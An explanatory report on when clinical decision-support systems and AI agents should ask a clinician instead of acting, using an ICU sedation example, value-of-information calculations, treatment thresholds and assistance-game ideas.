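# When Clinical Decision-Support Systems Should Ask a Clinician Instead of Acting

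## What is the difference between advising, acting and asking?

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses a patient's data to inform, recommend or carry out steps in care. Researchers built the first ones in the 1970s, mostly as academic projects that were slow to use and had few links to other hospital systems. Most now run inside the electronic health record or the software doctors use to enter orders. They show clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals) warnings that two drugs interact, reminders that a test is due, or ready-made sets of orders for common conditions. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the software matches the patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents a recommendation, and the clinician decides.

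*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) discusses newer systems called AI agents, which break a goal into steps and carry out some of those steps themselves. If told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment that prevents blood clots), an agent can retrieve the guideline, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring programme. Dinc and Ardic warn that an agent given too much freedom in planning may conflict with what the clinician intends or the patient prefers. When either is unclear, the system can act on the most likely interpretation, hold back, or ask.

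### What a system may do without a clinician

A patient on a ventilator in intensive care may receive a continuous sedative from a pump, because a breathing tube is hard to bear awake. Software with access to the patient's record and the pump could help with the sedation in four ways. It could inform clinicians by showing the past day's doses beside the nurses' sedation scores, or it could recommend a lower dose. It could also prepare an order for a lower dose and leave it pending until a clinician confirms it, or act alone and turn the pump down.

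*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divides this range into five levels of clinical autonomy. The level names below come from the article, and the illustrations are this report's own.

| Level | Name | The sedated patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system shows doses and sedation scores |
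| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system suggests a lower dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the order; nothing changes until a clinician confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system lowers the dose itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages sedation over days and revises its own plan |

At A2, unlike A1, the system prepares something that a computer can execute, but a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for that particular patient before anything happens. At A3, the system acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) also treats the step from A2 to A3 as a real change, because drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously involve different levels of agency.

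Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and action within a hospital's workflow, not to a product, so the same software can be at A3 when it requests a routine blood test and at A1 when it comments on sedation. A2 requires informed authorisation, which a clinician does not give by clicking "confirm" without reading the order. The scale is still a proposal. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and invented scenarios, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system the same level. They do not regard a higher level as progress in itself, and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

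Systems that act alone are older than AI agents. Patients who enter a German hospital often have to switch to equivalent drugs on that hospital's own list, and Heidelberg's hospital found that one in five of these substitutions was wrong. It built an algorithm into its ordering system which, as Sutton and colleagues report, could make the switch automatically in 91.6% of 202 cases, with no errors. The sample is small, but the case is instructive because the doctor clearly wanted the same treatment from the hospital's list.

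Often the aim is less clear, and then it matters a lot whether someone reviews the software's recommendation before it affects the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which sets out which of these programs count as medical devices, assumes that a clinician will weigh the recommendation along with "other information and factors of which the HCP [health care professional] is aware." At A0 and A1 the clinician adds those factors as a matter of course, but at A3 nobody adds them unless the system asks.

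### What counts as asking

A query is a question the system asks a clinician, and the answer can change what the system does next. An alert tells a clinician that something may need attention. It becomes a query only if it asks for an answer that the system uses.

Two examples from Sutton and colleagues show why a message's appearance is a poor guide to its function. At Cleveland Clinic, a notice appears when a patient's record matches the criteria for a clinical trial. The doctor fills in a form on the patient's eligibility and consent to be contacted, and the system forwards the chart to the study coordinator. The notice looks like an alert but works as a query. Many other systems ask clinicians why they rejected a recommendation, to help designers find out why users distrust the software. This question is not a query in the sense used here, because the answer does not change the patient's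 care.

A request for sign-off differs from a query. A system at level A2 must request confirmation of every order, even when there is no doubt about the right dose, because it has no authority to proceed without it. A system sends a query when it is uncertain, and it may have good reason to do so even with full authority over the pump. If a clinician refuses to confirm a lower dose, the order stops, but the system doesn't learn whether the patient should stay deeply sedated for an hour or for three days. The query "Is this patient having a breathing trial this morning?" is about the reason behind the dose, and a full answer settles several later decisions too. In practice the two can overlap, since a clinician who answers "yes" generally knows that the dose will then go down.

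Escalation means passing a case to a clinician because the system will not decide it alone. The clinician then makes the decision, whereas after a query the system continues with the answer it received. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026) describes a full version of escalation, in which the system loses some or all of its permission to act and a designated reviewer receives a timestamped record of the case.

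Hospitals can also divide the cases between software and staff. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system act alone on one subset of patients and only support the clinician with the others. This division doesn't settle what the system should do when the aim of treatment is unclear in one of its own cases. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) calls for explicit thresholds that sort the actions of kidney-care agents into those an agent may take automatically, those that need a clinician's confirmation and those that require escalation. That scheme also has no separate category for a short question that leaves the rest of the work with the agent.

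### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the goal

Suppose a system cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. This is uncertainty about a medical fact, which doesn't depend on what anyone has written down. More data, such as a blood culture that grows bacteria or a fall in blood pressure, will usually reduce the uncertainty, but waiting for it may be dangerous.

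Goal uncertainty is not knowing which outcome the patient or the care team is aiming for. The sedated patient is a good example. Sedation weakens the drive to breathe, which keeps patients on the ventilator for longer and so raises their risk of pneumonia and other complications. Many intensive care units therefore try to wake sedated patients once a day. In the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) protocol, staff first check for reasons to leave the sedative alone, such as raised pressure in the skull or a drug that paralyses the muscles. If they find none, they begin an awakening trial, in which they stop the sedative and see how the patient copes. Patients who cope and pass another safety screen go on to a breathing trial, in which staff take away most or all of the ventilator's support for up to two hours. In the randomised trial on which AHRQ based the protocol, patients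 who had both awakening and breathing trials spent about three fewer days on the ventilator than patients who had breathing trials alone.

Early one morning on such a unit, the system can lower a patient's dose so that the patient is awake in time for the day's trial. The patient's oxygen level is steady, and nothing in the record matches an item on the safety screen. The team probably wants the patient awake. But the evening before, the surgeon and the intensive care doctor agreed by telephone to operate at noon and to keep the patient deeply asleep until then. Nobody has entered this plan in the record. If the system lowers the dose, the patient wakes unnecessarily, perhaps in distress. If the system leaves the dose alone on a morning when there is no such plan, the patient misses the trial and may spend another day on the ventilator.

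More monitoring does not help here. The patient's blood pressure is the same whether or not two doctors spoke on the telephone.

The telephone call is invented, but the reasons for deep sedation are ordinary. A companion guide, AHRQ's *Introduction to Daily Care Processes*, lists surgery within the next 24 hours as a reason not to attempt an awakening trial. In severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, doctors often need deep sedation early on so that they can ventilate the lungs gently, according to *Sedation as an Immunomodulator of Inflammatory Responses in the Lung–Brain Axis* (2026). Deep sedation may even be part of a research protocol. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* (2025) describes a trial in which doctors keep patients randomly assigned to one group deeply sedated for 36 hours.

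Asking a clinician can reveal why a patient is deeply sedated. *Implementation of a national guideline for analgesia and sedation* (Riessen, Tränkle and colleagues, 2012) describes a German medical unit where an independent observer measured sedation 364 times in 37 ventilated patients and found the recommended light level in only 13% of measurements. The researchers asked the nurse in charge to explain each deviation. In 113 of the 295 questionnaires they analysed, the nurse answered that a procedure or nursing task had required deeper sedation for a short time. In 19 the reason was a doctor's order for deeper sedation, and in 14 it was that nobody had set a goal. These are the nurses' accounts of their own practice on a single unit, and the study does not report how many of the reasons were also in the chart.

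*A rapid evaluation of quality of sedation and ventilation care processes* (Luu Phuoc, Vo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that goals go unrecorded. It draws on observation, interviews and registry data from three intensive care units in Vietnam. Staff often set no explicit sedation target, and doctors left some attempts to reduce sedation undocumented, especially unsuccessful ones. When a doctor did set a target, it could lapse within hours because at the change of shift, one participant explained, "a new doctor will examine that patient and set his/her own target". Doctors also avoided reducing sedation at night and on holidays, for fear that a patient would pull out the breathing tube while few senior staff were present. Data about the patient's condition would not reveal this concern about staffing.

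Plain facts can also be missing or wrong in the record. Szentgyorgyi, Alder and colleagues audited 76 sedation assessments in a Manchester heart and lung unit for *Accuracy and Documentation of Richmond Agitation‐Sedation Scale Assessments* (2026). Nurses had completed the required hourly record in only a third of cases, and a quarter of the scores differed from the auditor's. Reassessing the patient corrects a missing or wrong score but doesn't supply a missing goal.

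Data can still make one goal much more likely than another, and on some units a guess would nearly always be right. *Inter-rater Agreement of Richmond Agitation Sedation Scale Assessments in Adult Patients* (2025) describes a Colorado teaching hospital where two units aim for light sedation in most patients and run the trials at around eight in the morning, unless the treating clinicians have decided that a patient needs deep sedation. If clinicians always recorded that decision, the system could look it up and would not need to ask. Doubt remains because they sometimes don't record it.

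Some hospitals have dealt with the same doubt by letting staff act unless a doctor objects. AHRQ's guide describes a collaborative of 12 intensive care units in which nurses and respiratory therapists began the daily trials for every patient who passed the screen, unless the doctor actively opted out. Awakening trials rose by 63%, and the complications that the project set out to prevent fell by 37%, but these figures compare the units with their own earlier performance and so cannot exclude other causes. Under an opt-out rule a doctor's silence counts as consent, whereas silence after a query is only a missing answer, so the system needs a default action, meaning whatever it does while it has no answer. The nurses and therapists were also at the bedside, where they could hear about a noon operation before they touched the pump, while software that reads only the record could not.

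In the sedation example, the team's probable goal is clear, but the obvious action might be wrong, and someone on the unit could resolve the doubt with a brief answer. Whether the system should ask depends on whether the query is worth the clinician's attention and the delay to the decision, and on whether clinicians can answer correctly and in time.

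## How is the value of a question worked out?

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the next action enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard measure of that improvement, called the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) shows how to calculate it when someone can either decide now or pay for more information first. One of the book's examples is the choice between an old drug with a known cure rate and a new drug whose cure rate is unknown. Later authors often also credit Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

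### Belief, utility and the best immediate action

In the sedation example, the system can lower the dose now or leave it unchanged. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the goal "awake" and 0.3 to the goal "deep" (asleep until the noon operation). These two probabilities are its belief.

Each action has a utility score under each goal, and all the scores are fictitious. An action that fits the team's goal scores 10. Holding the dose when the team wants the patient awake scores 4, because the patient is safe but misses the trial. Lowering the dose when the team wants deep sedation scores −40, because a patient about to have surgery wakes in distress with a tube in the throat. Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding 100 to all four would not change the conclusions below.

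| Action | Team wants "awake" (0.7) | Team wants "deep" (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the dose | 10 | −40 | −5.0 |
| Hold the dose | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |

The last column is the average of an action's scores, weighted by the belief:

EU(a) = Σ b(g) × U(a, g)

Here, a is an action, g is a goal, b(g) is the probability of that goal, U(a, g) is the utility of the action under that goal, and Σ is the sum over all goals. The expected utility of lowering the dose is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5.0, and that of leaving it unchanged is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. Although the team probably wants the patient awake, the system's best action without asking is to leave the pump alone. The value of deciding now, V(b), is the expected utility of the best action, 5.8.

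### What an answer adds

Suppose the system can ask "Should this patient stay deeply sedated this morning?" and is certain to get a correct, immediate answer. It lowers the dose if the answer is no and keeps the dose unchanged if the answer is yes, scoring 10 either way. The system does not know beforehand which answer it will get, so it weights each score by its current belief in that answer, which gives an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. Without the answer, the expected utility is 5.8, so the value of perfect information is 4.2. Clinicians can be mistaken or slow to reply, so a real query is worth less.

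The general formulas allow for any question q and any set of possible answers y:

V after asking = Σ p(y) × V(b after y)

VoI(q) = V after asking − V(b)

For each possible answer, the first formula takes the expected utility of the best action under the system's updated belief and weights it by p(y), the probability of that answer. The second subtracts the expected utility the system could have achieved without asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same formulas, in nearly the same notation, for assistants built on language models.

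Counting losses also gives the figure of 4.2. If the system holds the dose and the team wanted the patient awake, it loses 6 points compared with the best action. If the team wanted deep sedation, it loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the opportunity loss and prove that it always equals the value of perfect information. On three mornings in ten, the clinician would confirm that the dose should stay as it is, and the interruption would achieve nothing. The benefit on the other seven mornings therefore has to outweigh the burden of interrupting the clinician on all ten.

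### Subtracting the cost of asking

The last step is to subtract the cost of asking, c:

Net value of the question = VoI(q) − c

The system asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, it takes the best immediate action. If a query carries a penalty of 1 point, the query about sedation has a net value of 3.2, and the system should send it. If the penalty is 5 points, the net value falls below zero, and the system should hold the dose without asking.

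Subtracting c only makes sense if it is on the same scale as the utilities, so a hospital has to be able to say how many interrupted minutes are as bad as one missed breathing trial. Raiffa and Schlaifer discuss this condition and note that the common scale need not be money. It could be patients cured or hours of work, as long as each extra unit counts for about as much as the last.

An answer that takes no effort to get can never make the best action worse on average, as long as the same actions remain available and are as good as before. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof of this well-known result. It holds because a system with the answer can still do whatever it would have done without it. If the doctor replies after the time for the trial has passed, the condition fails, and even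 a question that takes no effort to answer can leave the patient worse off.

### The threshold for acting

How sure must the system be before it lowers the dose without asking? Let p be the probability that the team wants the patient awake. The two actions are equally good when

10p − 40(1 − p) = 4p + 10(1 − p)

which simplifies to 6p = 50(1 − p), so p = 50/56, or about 0.89. Below that the system should hold, and above it the system should lower the dose.

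Doctors have used this reasoning for decades to decide when to treat a disease that they cannot confirm. The usual source is Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write out the derivation. The benefit B is the gain from treating a patient who has the disease, and the harm H is the loss from treating one who does not. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds

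1 / (1 + B/H)

In the sedation example, lowering the dose counts as the treatment. The benefit is 10 − 4 = 6 and the harm is 10 − (−40) = 50, which again gives a threshold of 0.89. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. Lowering the dose wrongly is about eight times as bad as missing a trial, so the system needs odds of more than eight to one that lowering is right before it does so.

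Because a doctor who can order a test has a third option, Pauker and Kassirer replace the single threshold with two in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only between them. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, adds an explicit cost for the test. If the test never errs, the lower threshold is the cost of the test divided by B, and the upper one is 1 minus the cost divided by H.

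A query to a clinician works the same way as a test. At a cost of 1, the system should ask whenever the probability of "awake" is between 0.17 and 0.98, which covers nearly every morning when there is any doubt. The range narrows to 0.50–0.94 at a cost of 3 and 0.83–0.90 at a cost of 5. Above a cost of about 5.4, asking is never worthwhile.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies the same two thresholds to a user's goals. The software, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

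### Why "ask when unsure" is a poor rule

A system that ignores utilities and asks whenever its belief is close to even can choose poorly when to ask, as the sedation example shows. The table below compares the value of a perfect answer with the system's uncertainty, measured as entropy. Entropy is 1 bit when two goals are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

| Probability of "awake" | Uncertainty (bits) | Best action without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
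|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.88 | Hold | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Hold | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | Hold | 4.2 |
| 0.89 (threshold) | 0.49 | Either | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | Lower | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Lower | 0.5 |

Uncertainty about the goal is greatest at a probability of 0.50, but the question is worth most at the threshold, where the system is fairly sure of the goal but cannot tell which action is better. Uncertainty is the same at 0.30 and 0.70, yet the question is worth more than twice as much at 0.70, because the system would hold the dose in both cases and is more likely to be wrong to do so at 0.70.

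The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as on the system's belief about the goal. Suppose a nurse at the bedside sees the patient begin to stir and turns the pump back up before any harm is done. A wrong lowering now scores 5 instead of −40. The expected utility of lowering the dose becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, which is more than the 5.8 for holding it. The threshold for acting drops from 0.89 to 0.45, and a perfect answer is worth only 1.5 points. If asking lowers the score by 2 points, the system should ask in the original case and act without asking in this one, even though its uncertainty about the goal is 0.88 bits in both.

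However, designers should be careful about calling an action reversible, because the score of 5 depends on someone being there to notice. At night on the Vietnamese units described earlier, with few senior staff present, the original −40 may be more accurate, even for the same patient, drug and pump.

Many assistants ask when they are unsure, and some keep asking until their confidence passes a fixed level. Dong and colleagues object that a fixed level ignores the stakes and has to be tuned again for every task. In one of their tests, a correct guess at an animal scores 1 and a correct medical diagnosis scores 10. If the system's beliefs were the same in both games and a wrong guess scored 0, the same question would be worth ten times as much in the medical game.

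Another version picks the question with the highest expected information gain, the amount the answer is expected to reduce entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this is a special case of the value of information, in which the logarithm of the system's own belief replaces the utility of the result. The rule is therefore correct for a system whose only purpose is to be certain. In their test on ambiguous questions with simulated users, an assistant that followed information gain asked up to nine questions per conversation. An assistant that used the value of information gave slightly better answers after asking between five and six.

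People don't follow the ideal rule closely either. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Participants asked for clarification more often when they could not tell what the customer wanted, but only when the list of drinks was long enough to be a nuisance to recite, which roughly matches the calculation. In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Any doubt about the instruction raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, while a more serious potential mistake raised it by between 4 and 5. The situations were imagined and the consequences were mild by hospital standards, but the result suggests that a designer who relies on intuition will give too much weight to doubt and too little to harm.

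### Answers that change nothing

An answer has value only if it could lead the system to do something different. Raiffa and Schlaifer illustrate this with a graph in which new information has zero value wherever it does not change the original choice.

Suppose that, instead of asking about the goal itself, the system asks the bedside nurse, "Has a surgeon been to see this patient since yesterday?" Nurses would answer "no" on 61% of mornings when the team wants the patient awake and 25% of mornings when it wants deep sedation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies each goal's prior probability by the chance of the answer under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of "awake" rises from 0.70 to 0.85 after a "no" and falls to 0.55 after a "yes". The two answers are about equally likely.

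The question is sensible and quick to answer, and the system learns something about the goal from either reply. But 0.85 and 0.55 are both below the threshold of 0.89, so the system holds the dose whatever the nurse says. The average expected utility stays at 5.8, so the value of the question is zero, or negative once the interruption is counted. A rule based on information gain would still give the question a positive value, because the expected entropy falls by 0.08 bits.

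A designer can check any query without estimating utilities by listing what the system would do after each possible answer. If the action is always the same, the designer should remove the query.

### When one question at a time is too few

The calculation so far assumes that the system asks a single question, receives the answer and then acts. Most practical systems use this calculation and repeat it after each answer, so they may ask several questions. They can still stop too early, because two questions may be worth asking together when neither is worth asking alone.

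Suppose the system can also ask the nurse, "Has the operating theatre rung about this patient?" This question is as informative as the one about the surgeon's visit, and is also worth zero on its own. For a given goal, the two answers are independent. If the nurse answers "no" to both, which happens on about 28% of mornings, the probability of "awake" rises above the threshold to 0.93, and the system can lower the dose. Together, the two questions are worth about 0.6 points. A system that looks only one step ahead would value each question at zero and ask neither.

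Bilgic and Getoor (2014), in *Value of Information Lattice*, describe the same fault in software that chooses medical tests. Chest pain alone may not distinguish a cold from heart disease, but chest pain and a blood test together may. In the extreme case, two results are each useless alone but settle the diagnosis together. Across five medical datasets, they found that the one-step strategy often avoided ordering tests because it did not account for the benefit of several in combination. They also note that doctors usually order a batch of tests at once, which a one-step calculation does not represent.

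One remedy is to evaluate every possible set of questions, but the work grows very quickly with the number of questions. Ten candidate questions form 1,023 different sets, each with many possible combinations of answers. Bilgic and Getoor reduce the work by leaving out sets that contain a redundant test. For example, if a chest X-ray makes a skin test for tuberculosis unnecessary, no set needs both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one step ahead and acknowledge that their estimate is "tractable but myopic".

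A clinical system can often replace several small questions with one direct question to the right person, and it should check whether this is possible before asking them. The two questions to the nurse gave indirect evidence about the goal and were together worth 0.6. A direct question about the goal was worth up to 4.2 and takes no longer to answer.

A one-step calculation also undervalues a single good question. If the doctor replies that the patient is going to surgery at noon, the system can use that answer to decide how to run the pump now and for the rest of the morning. The calculation above includes only the answer's benefit to the first decision.

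### What if the numbers are guesses?

No hospital can measure the value of waking a patient before surgery precisely enough to set it at −40, so a reader may reasonably ask whether a calculation that uses such numbers is any better than a clinician's or a designer's judgement.

Raiffa and Schlaifer expected this objection. They argue that a responsible person's preferences and probabilities usually rest on substantial evidence, and that writing them down makes the decision consistent with that evidence. This is partly true of the sedation example. A unit could estimate the 0.3 by counting how often the team turned out to have a plan for deep sedation on mornings when the record held none. The randomised trial behind the AHRQ protocol provides some evidence about the harm of a missed trial. The distress of a patient who wakes at the wrong moment is harder to quantify.

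A designer who leaves the numbers out is still guessing at them, because, as Horvitz notes, any threshold set by hand implies a set of utilities. A rule to lower the dose only when the system is 95% sure implies that lowering it wrongly is 19 times as bad as missing a chance to try a lower dose. If the designer would not defend that ratio, the rule is wrong. Writing the ratio down at least lets clinicians argue about it.

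The table below changes one assumption at a time to show how each affects the result.

| Assumption | Best action without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Hold | 4.2 |
| Wrong lowering scores −20, not −40 | Hold | 4.2 |
| Wrong lowering scores 0 | Lower | 3.0 |
| Wrong lowering scores 5 | Lower | 1.5 |
| Missed trial scores 0, not 4 | Hold | 7.0 |
| Missed trial scores 8 | Hold | 1.4 |

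The most disputable number, −40, has little effect on the result. Any score below −4 gives the same answer, because the system would hold the dose anyway and the only possible loss is the missed trial. The score for the missed trial matters much more, but if a query subtracts 1 point, asking is right in every row of the table. Hospital staff who cannot agree on the numbers may still find that every number they would accept leads to the same decision.

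When the penalty for a query is higher, the guesses start to matter. If the penalty is 4 points, the system should ask when the probability of "awake" is 0.7, where the question is worth 4.2 points, and hold without asking when it is 0.6, where the question is worth 3.6. A small error near such a boundary matters little, because the wrong choice loses less than half a point.

Large errors in estimating harm, however, do more damage when they understate the harm than when they overstate it. Suppose asking a question reduces utility by 2 points. If designers treat a wrong lowering as harmless (5) when it is really serious (−40), the system lowers the dose without asking and gets an expected utility of −5 instead of the 8 it would have got by asking, a loss of 13 points. If they treat a harmless action as serious, the system asks an unnecessary question and gets 8 instead of 8.5. When staff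 cannot agree on how bad a mistake would be, the designers should therefore use the more pessimistic estimate. This argument works only while the penalty for asking is modest, and a system that assumes the worst about every action will send many queries.

Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend formal analysis only for the parts of a decision where it is likely to be useful, and they leave the choice of which actions to consider to intuition. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not widely used the threshold model, in part because its thresholds look implausibly different from those doctors apply in practice. They attribute some of the gap to misuse. One common error is to count the same thing twice. For example, a designer might move the −40 closer to zero because operations at noon are rare, when the 0.3 already reflects that.

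Djulbegovic and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to differences in values. The original model does not explicitly account for people weighing benefits and harms differently, so they add a factor for how heavily the decision-maker counts the harm. If the harm of a wrong awakening counts double, the threshold for lowering the dose rises from 0.89 to 0.94. A patient who remembers waking on a ventilator might want the higher threshold, while a doctor worried about pneumonia might not.

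## Whose goal is uncertain, and who can settle it?

In the sedation example, the surgeon, the intensive care doctor and the patient might each supply different utilities. A system that is unsure of the goal therefore has to work out whose goal it needs to know before it asks anyone, because the person who is easiest to reach may not know the answer.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

When two treatments are both medically reasonable, the better one depends on what the patient cares about. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (*BMJ*, 2012) gives the example of Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer who has a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. She regrets the operation after learning that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. The diagnosis was correct and the surgery went well, but the doctor had misjudged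 what Susan would have chosen if she had known her options. The article cites evidence that such errors are common. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did.

Goals can also change during a hospital stay. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors often give patients with sepsis fluid early on to correct low blood pressure, and may later have to remove it before it harms the organs. If the team told a system on Monday that it wanted more fluid, the system could harm the patient by acting on that answer on Thursday.

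Patients change their own goals too. For *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* (2024), Auriemma, Song and colleagues read the notes of 109 patients in three Pennsylvania hospitals, all with at least a 50% chance of dying within six months. They classified the main goal of each recorded discussion as comfort, keeping or regaining function, living longer, or unclear. Of the 77 patients with more than one discussion, 66 later had a different goal, most often comfort.

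The noon operation in the sedation example is an unrecorded plan. Researchers have studied a real equivalent, code status, which is the instruction on whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient. *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease* reports a search for the code status of 85 patients who came to an emergency department. The researchers found it for 31 patients but could not find it for the other 54 after looking for up to 15 minutes.

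Finally, the people involved may disagree. *Medical Professionals' Treatment Decisions for Critical Patients With Ambiguous Treatment Wishes* presented one case to surgeons, intensive care doctors and nurses. The patient had complications after an operation, might need another one, and had left unclear wishes about treatment. Surgeons were more likely to call the second operation lifesaving, and intensive care doctors were more likely to try to wake the patient. A system that asked "Should this patient stay sedated?" could get a different answer depending on which clinician it asked.

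*Conflict in intensive care units* (2026), by Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, gives one reason for this split. Many surgeons treat a patient's consent to an operation as an agreement to accept life support afterwards, and 62% of surgeons in a US survey endorsed this kind of informal contract. Open disagreement is less common than these attitudes might suggest. *Effect of divergences about patient's care plan on the outcome* found that intensive care staff and the patient's own doctors disagreed about the plan in 31 of 357 cases.

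Families and patients can also disagree. Auriemma and colleagues quote a note about a patient who wanted to stop treatment and move to comfort care. Her daughter felt that removing life support was "murder or passive suicide". The patient, who could not speak aloud, nodded and mouthed to her daughter that she was ready.

### Who can answer?

The system should look in the record first, because that interrupts nobody. The Angina Communication Tool, a Stanford program from the 1980s that Jimison (2013) describes in *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models*, already worked this way. It ranked its questions by value of information and assigned each a burden based on the time and difficulty involved. Facts already in the chart, such as age and test results, carried almost no burden. A question about how far the patient could walk carried more, and a formal exercise to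 measure the patient's preferences carried the most. The program suggested stopping when the next question's burden exceeded its value.

Searching records for a patient's goals has become easier since then. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of the field, reports that researchers now use language models to find discussions of patients' goals in clinical notes. In the emergency department study, staff could find a code status within a minute if it was behind the right icon but needed about four minutes if it was in an old discharge summary, and software could search both places.

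The search still has to cover the right record. *Charting the future*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions, found that in the last six weeks of life every patient's nursing home chart held a resuscitation preference, but 37% of general practitioners' records did not. An entry can also be wrong. *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation decision-making process* reviews a study in which patients' stated preferences differed from the code status in their charts in 23.7% of cases, and in 40% of cases where the patient had an advance directive (written instructions for future care). A correct entry may still be hard to interpret. In a study by Auriemma and colleagues, two doctors who independently classified the same discussions agreed three times in four.

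If the record does not settle the matter, the right person to ask depends on the type of question. The general rule in the *BMJ* article is that the doctor is the expert on medicine and the patient is the expert on his or her own priorities. The table applies this rule to the sedated patient.

| What the system needs to know | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the patient receiving a drug that paralyses the muscles? | The record |
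| Is there an operation today that needs deep sedation? | The record, or else the surgeon or intensive care doctor |
| Would the patient accept months on a ventilator for a chance of living longer? | The patient, or a surrogate if the patient cannot take part |
| The surgeon wants the patient asleep and the intensive care doctor wants the patient awake. Which plan stands? | Whoever the hospital has made responsible, after escalation |

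A surrogate is someone who speaks for a patient who cannot decide. Jabaley and colleagues explain that the surrogate's authority varies between countries. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the law usually makes a family member the default decision-maker. In the United Kingdom, clinicians usually decide in the patient's best interests after consulting those close to the patient, unless the patient has appointed an attorney or made a valid advance decision. A system therefore needs to distinguish between a call to a patient's daughter in Boston, which may produce a decision, and one in London, which may produce evidence about the patient's wishes.

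An intensive care patient may be able to answer. Jabaley and colleagues report that, according to policy statements, at least a quarter of these patients can take part in some aspects of their care, and lighter sedation is increasing the number. Asking the doctor is a poor substitute. In two studies the paper cites, doctors did not know in about half of cases that their patients wished to avoid resuscitation.

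Queries, as defined here, go to a clinician even when the missing goal is the patient's. In that case, the query should make clear whose goal it is. For example, if the decision is about a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck), a clinician asked "Does the patient want a tracheostomy?" might guess, whereas "Has anyone asked the patient about a tracheostomy?" would prompt them to find out.

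### A machine that shares the goal but does not know it

The usual way to build a system that acts is to give it an objective to pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, instead proposes what is now usually called an assistance game, played by a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a belief about θ, updates that belief by watching what the human does, and tries to maximise the human's reward throughout.

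The arrangement avoids a common confusion about learning from people. A robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should adopt the goal of getting that person coffee, not of getting coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and its belief about θ, not on the history that led to that belief. The sedation example has the same structure, where θ is either "awake" or "deep" and the belief gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

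The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office items and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that did not know the person's preferences at the start would then infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, at a loss of 0.04, the robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A doctor who takes ten seconds to enter the noon operation in the record also gives up a little for a much larger gain.

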